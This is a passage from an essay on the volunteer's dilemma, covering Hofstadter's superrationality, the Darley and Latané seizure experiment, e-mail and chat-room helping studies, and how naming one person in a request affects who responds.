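Hofstadter argues that an answer determined by reason must be the same for everyone. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13 correctly, they will get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, a rational participant should expect the other nineteen to reach whatever conclusion he reaches. He should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everybody follows the same rule, and pick the rule that is best for him. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so.

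Diekmann considered applying superrationality to the volunteer's dilemma. If every member holds back with probability q, each gets b(1 − q^N) − c(1 − q) on average, which is highest when q = (c/(Nb))^(1/(N − 1)). In the department of ten, each member would hold back 60 per cent of the time instead of 77 per cent. The chance that nobody fetches the key would fall from 7.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and each member's average payoff would rise from 9 to about 9.5.

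As Diekmann says, this rule isn't an equilibrium. If a member's nine colleagues follow it, the chance that none of them will fetch the key is only 1 per cent. Fetching it himself then gains him 0.1 on average but loses him 1, so he does better to stay in his office.

The driver's best rule passed this test because the same person bore the gains and losses from each choice. A member who fetches the key bears the whole loss but gets only a tenth of the benefit. If he cared as much about his colleagues' payoffs as his own, a 1 per cent chance of saving the meeting would be worth 1 to him. That equals what he loses by running the errand, so he would have no reason to depart from the rule.

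Hofstadter's opponents object that one person's choice has no effect on what the others do. Hofstadter heard this from his friends when he wrote to twenty of them, inviting each to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against all the rest. Each player had to choose once, for all nineteen games, whether to cooperate or defect. They would get $57 each if everyone cooperated and $19 each if everyone defected, but whatever the others did, a player earned more by defecting. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, so he defected. Thirteen others also defected. The fourteen defectors got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each.

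Hofstadter claimed that one player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, not that it influences them, so this is the same dispute that causal and evidential decision theorists have about the driver. His friends' answers are still a problem for him, because a player can treat his own conclusion as a guide to other people's only if they reason as he does, and these twenty didn't. One of the six cooperators had tossed a coin, and another said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

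The argument also has a gap. If all rational people reach the same conclusion, they might all conclude that they should defect. Hofstadter accepts that his point about shared reasoning holds whether they all cooperate or all defect. To recommend cooperating, he has to treat a player's conclusion as undecided while assuming that everyone else's will match it, and a critic like Nagel denies that a player may do that.

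Even people who all want to act together may not trust each other enough to do it. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nineteen others will refrain. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than about 89 per cent likely to refrain. A player who thinks his classmates are slightly less reliable than that should press, and he may suspect that they think the same of him.

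Hofstadter also ran a real lottery for the readers of *Scientific American*. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries by writing it on a postcard. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. By his calculation, each of them should have rolled a die with 6,667 faces and sent in a single entry if one particular face came up. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Over half of them asked for one entry, but fourteen asked for a googolplex, a number far too long to write out, and the prize shrank to almost nothing. A few readers told him they had rolled and not entered.

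### A seizure heard over an intercom

After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, psychologists became interested in requests that nobody answers. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing, though it later acknowledged that it had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and how much they saw. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that the neighbours had failed to act partly because each knew that others were watching.

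To test this, Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone was on at a time, and the experimenter said that he wouldn't be listening. Each student was the only real participant, and the other voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer and choke, and asked whether "somebody" could give him a little help. Darley and Latané timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

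| Others the student believed were listening | Students | Reported it before the fit ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed she was the only listener reported the seizure within the six minutes allowed, compared with only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

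Darley and Latané call this diffusion of responsibility. A lone listener knows that any help has to come from her. When there are several listeners, they share the responsibility and any blame, and each can suppose that somebody else is already on the way. Unlike the muddy children, who can see who stays put, the students were in separate rooms and could not tell what the other listeners were doing. This rules out another common explanation, that people take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

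The students who stayed in their rooms don't seem to have worked out the odds and decided to hold back. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané think they were still deciding what to do. On a checklist afterwards, 26 of 65 students said that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 that they had suspected a fake. Such doubts could stop anyone from helping, but they were no more common in the larger groups, so they don't explain the differences in the table. Students who believed that others were listening said this had made no difference to them, which suggests that people may leave a request to others without noticing it.

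The experiment was small, but many later ones had similar results. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, which statistically combined earlier studies with more than 7,700 participants in total, found that overall, people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when an attacker was on the scene, perhaps because danger makes it clearer that somebody needs help and because other bystanders can assist.

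### E-mails to one person or to fifty

Greg Barron told Swearingen (2004) that he had once needed an address and wondered whether to write to the two people who might have it together or separately. He and Eldad Yechiam then tested this on 240 people at the Technion in Israel. Writing as an invented student, they asked whether the institute had a biology faculty, and sent the question to some people individually and to others in groups of five. Of those who saw only their own address, 64 per cent replied, compared with half of those in a group.

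Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, varied how many people seemed to have received a request for help. They e-mailed 400 graduate students in the name of a fellow student who couldn't find the library's website. The message asked whether "you", "one of the 2 of you", "one of the 15 of you" or "one of the 50 of you" would send the address. The other names listed were made up. Of the 100 students in each group, 38 replied when they seemed to be the only recipient, 33 when there seemed to be one other, and 14 whether there seemed to be 14 or 49 others.

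The replies didn't fall steadily as the lists grew. Blair and colleagues suggest that a student who sees one name beside his own may doubt that the other person got the message, while one who sees only his own may suspect a mass mailing. A list of fifty also looks much like a list of fifteen in an e-mail program that shows only the first few names.

An earlier study used the same four list sizes to ask people to answer a survey, and response rates did not differ. Surveys need many respondents, so even a person who saw only his own name probably assumed that the sender had written to many others. If so, a recipient's response depends on how many others he thinks could do the job, and the address line is only one clue to that. Blair and colleagues also cite experiments by Leonard Bickman in which bystanders who couldn't help made no difference to whether a person helped. In the terms used for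 the lobby notice, people seem to respond to the size of the class that could act rather than the size of the audience.

In a study by Markey, a researcher entered 400 internet chat rooms over thirty days, each with 2 to 19 other people in it, and asked how to look up someone's profile. When the researcher asked the whole room, help took longer to arrive when more people were there. When the researcher asked one person by name, the delay was almost unrelated to the number of people there. Blair and colleagues note that Markey didn't assign people to rooms at random, so the busier rooms may have differed in other ways.

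### Whether a larger group is worse for the person asking

A man having a seizure doesn't need everybody to come. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)^n, the formula that Darley and Latané use. Applying it to both experiments gives these figures:

| Request | People who could respond | Each person's chance of responding | Chance that at least one responds |
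|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, by the end of the fit | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| | 2 | 62% | 86% |
| | 5 | 31% | 84% |
| E-mail about the library | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| | 2 | 33% | 55% |
| | 15 | 14% | 90% |
| | 50 | 14% | over 99% |

The man's chances of getting help by the end of the fit were about the same whatever the size of the group, but help came later in a larger group. Darley and Latané calculate that after 45 seconds he had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and no chance from five. Time mattered less to the student looking for the library, and e-mailing a long list was clearly better than e-mailing a single address. Writing to fifteen people separately would have worked better still, though the student would have had to send fourteen more e-mails and might have received five or six answers.

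Neither result fits the volunteer's dilemma well, since the model predicts that a larger group is more likely to produce no help. Experiments in which people play the game for money don't fit it well either. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* also argues that the evidence doesn't support the prediction about whole groups, and proposes a different solution to the game.

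Goeree and colleagues explain their result by adding some randomness to people's choices. In a large group, even a little randomness has a large effect. In the equilibrium for a hundred people, each helps only about 2 per cent of the time. If each helped 5 per cent of the time, through error or kindness, the chance that nobody helped would fall from 9.8 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

In a study published in 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten disputes, and usually several did. Somebody was more likely to step in when more people were present. This doesn't contradict Darley and Latané, because each person may still have been less likely to act than he would have been alone. Bystanders on a street, unlike people in separate closed rooms, can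 also see whether anyone else has stepped in. And a second person can usefully help to separate two men, whereas a second member who went to fetch the key would be wasting his effort.

### What naming someone changes

The secretary could have written to all ten members, "Anna, would you fetch the key?" This request, together with Anna's belief that she is Anna, implies that she is to go. Naming her also makes it her fault if the room stays locked. Other wordings can have one of these effects without the other.

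| Wording | Who is meant | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| "Would one of you fetch the key?" | Any of the ten | Nobody in particular |
| The same request, with all ten names at the top | Any of the ten, by name | Nobody in particular |
| "Anna looks after the room, but would one of you fetch the key?" | Any of the ten | Anna |
| "Anna, would you fetch the key?" | Anna | Anna |

Naming the recipient of a request does little to get a reply if everyone else is named too. Each student who received the e-mail about the library could see his own name in the address line, so he had good reason to believe that the message was for him. But the address line also named fourteen or forty-nine other people, and 86 per cent of the students on those lists didn't reply.

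In Markey's chat rooms, using one person's name settled both who was meant and who was responsible, so the results can't show which mattered. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that settling who is meant could be enough. Once all ten members have read that Anna is to go, each expects the others to leave it to her. Anna then gets 9 by going and 0 by staying, so she goes and her colleagues stay. This is one of the equilibria with a single helper, and the members can reach it without blame as long as they have all read the same message.

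Barron emphasises responsibility, and told Swearingen that the easiest way to end the dilemma is to designate someone, because doing nothing is then worse for the person whose job it is. If Anna would lose more than 1 in embarrassment by not going, she should fetch the key even if she thinks a colleague may already have gone. A help desk can likewise send round any number of copies of a request, provided that everyone knows whose job it is to answer. Barron also points out that people copied in on an e-mail are hardly expected to reply. The sender has included them in the audience but not in the addressed class.

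A request to one named person fails whenever she misses it. If Anna misses one message in ten, the room will stay locked 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 7.7 per cent that the model predicts for a request to all ten. "Whoever is on duty this week should fetch the key" fails if the member on duty has forgotten that it is his week, because he will stay put, as Lingens did when he read the notice about himself. The secretary would do better to add a second name: "If Anna hasn't answered by half past eleven, Ben should go." If Ben is as reliable as Anna and they miss messages independently, the room will stay locked 1 per cent of the time.
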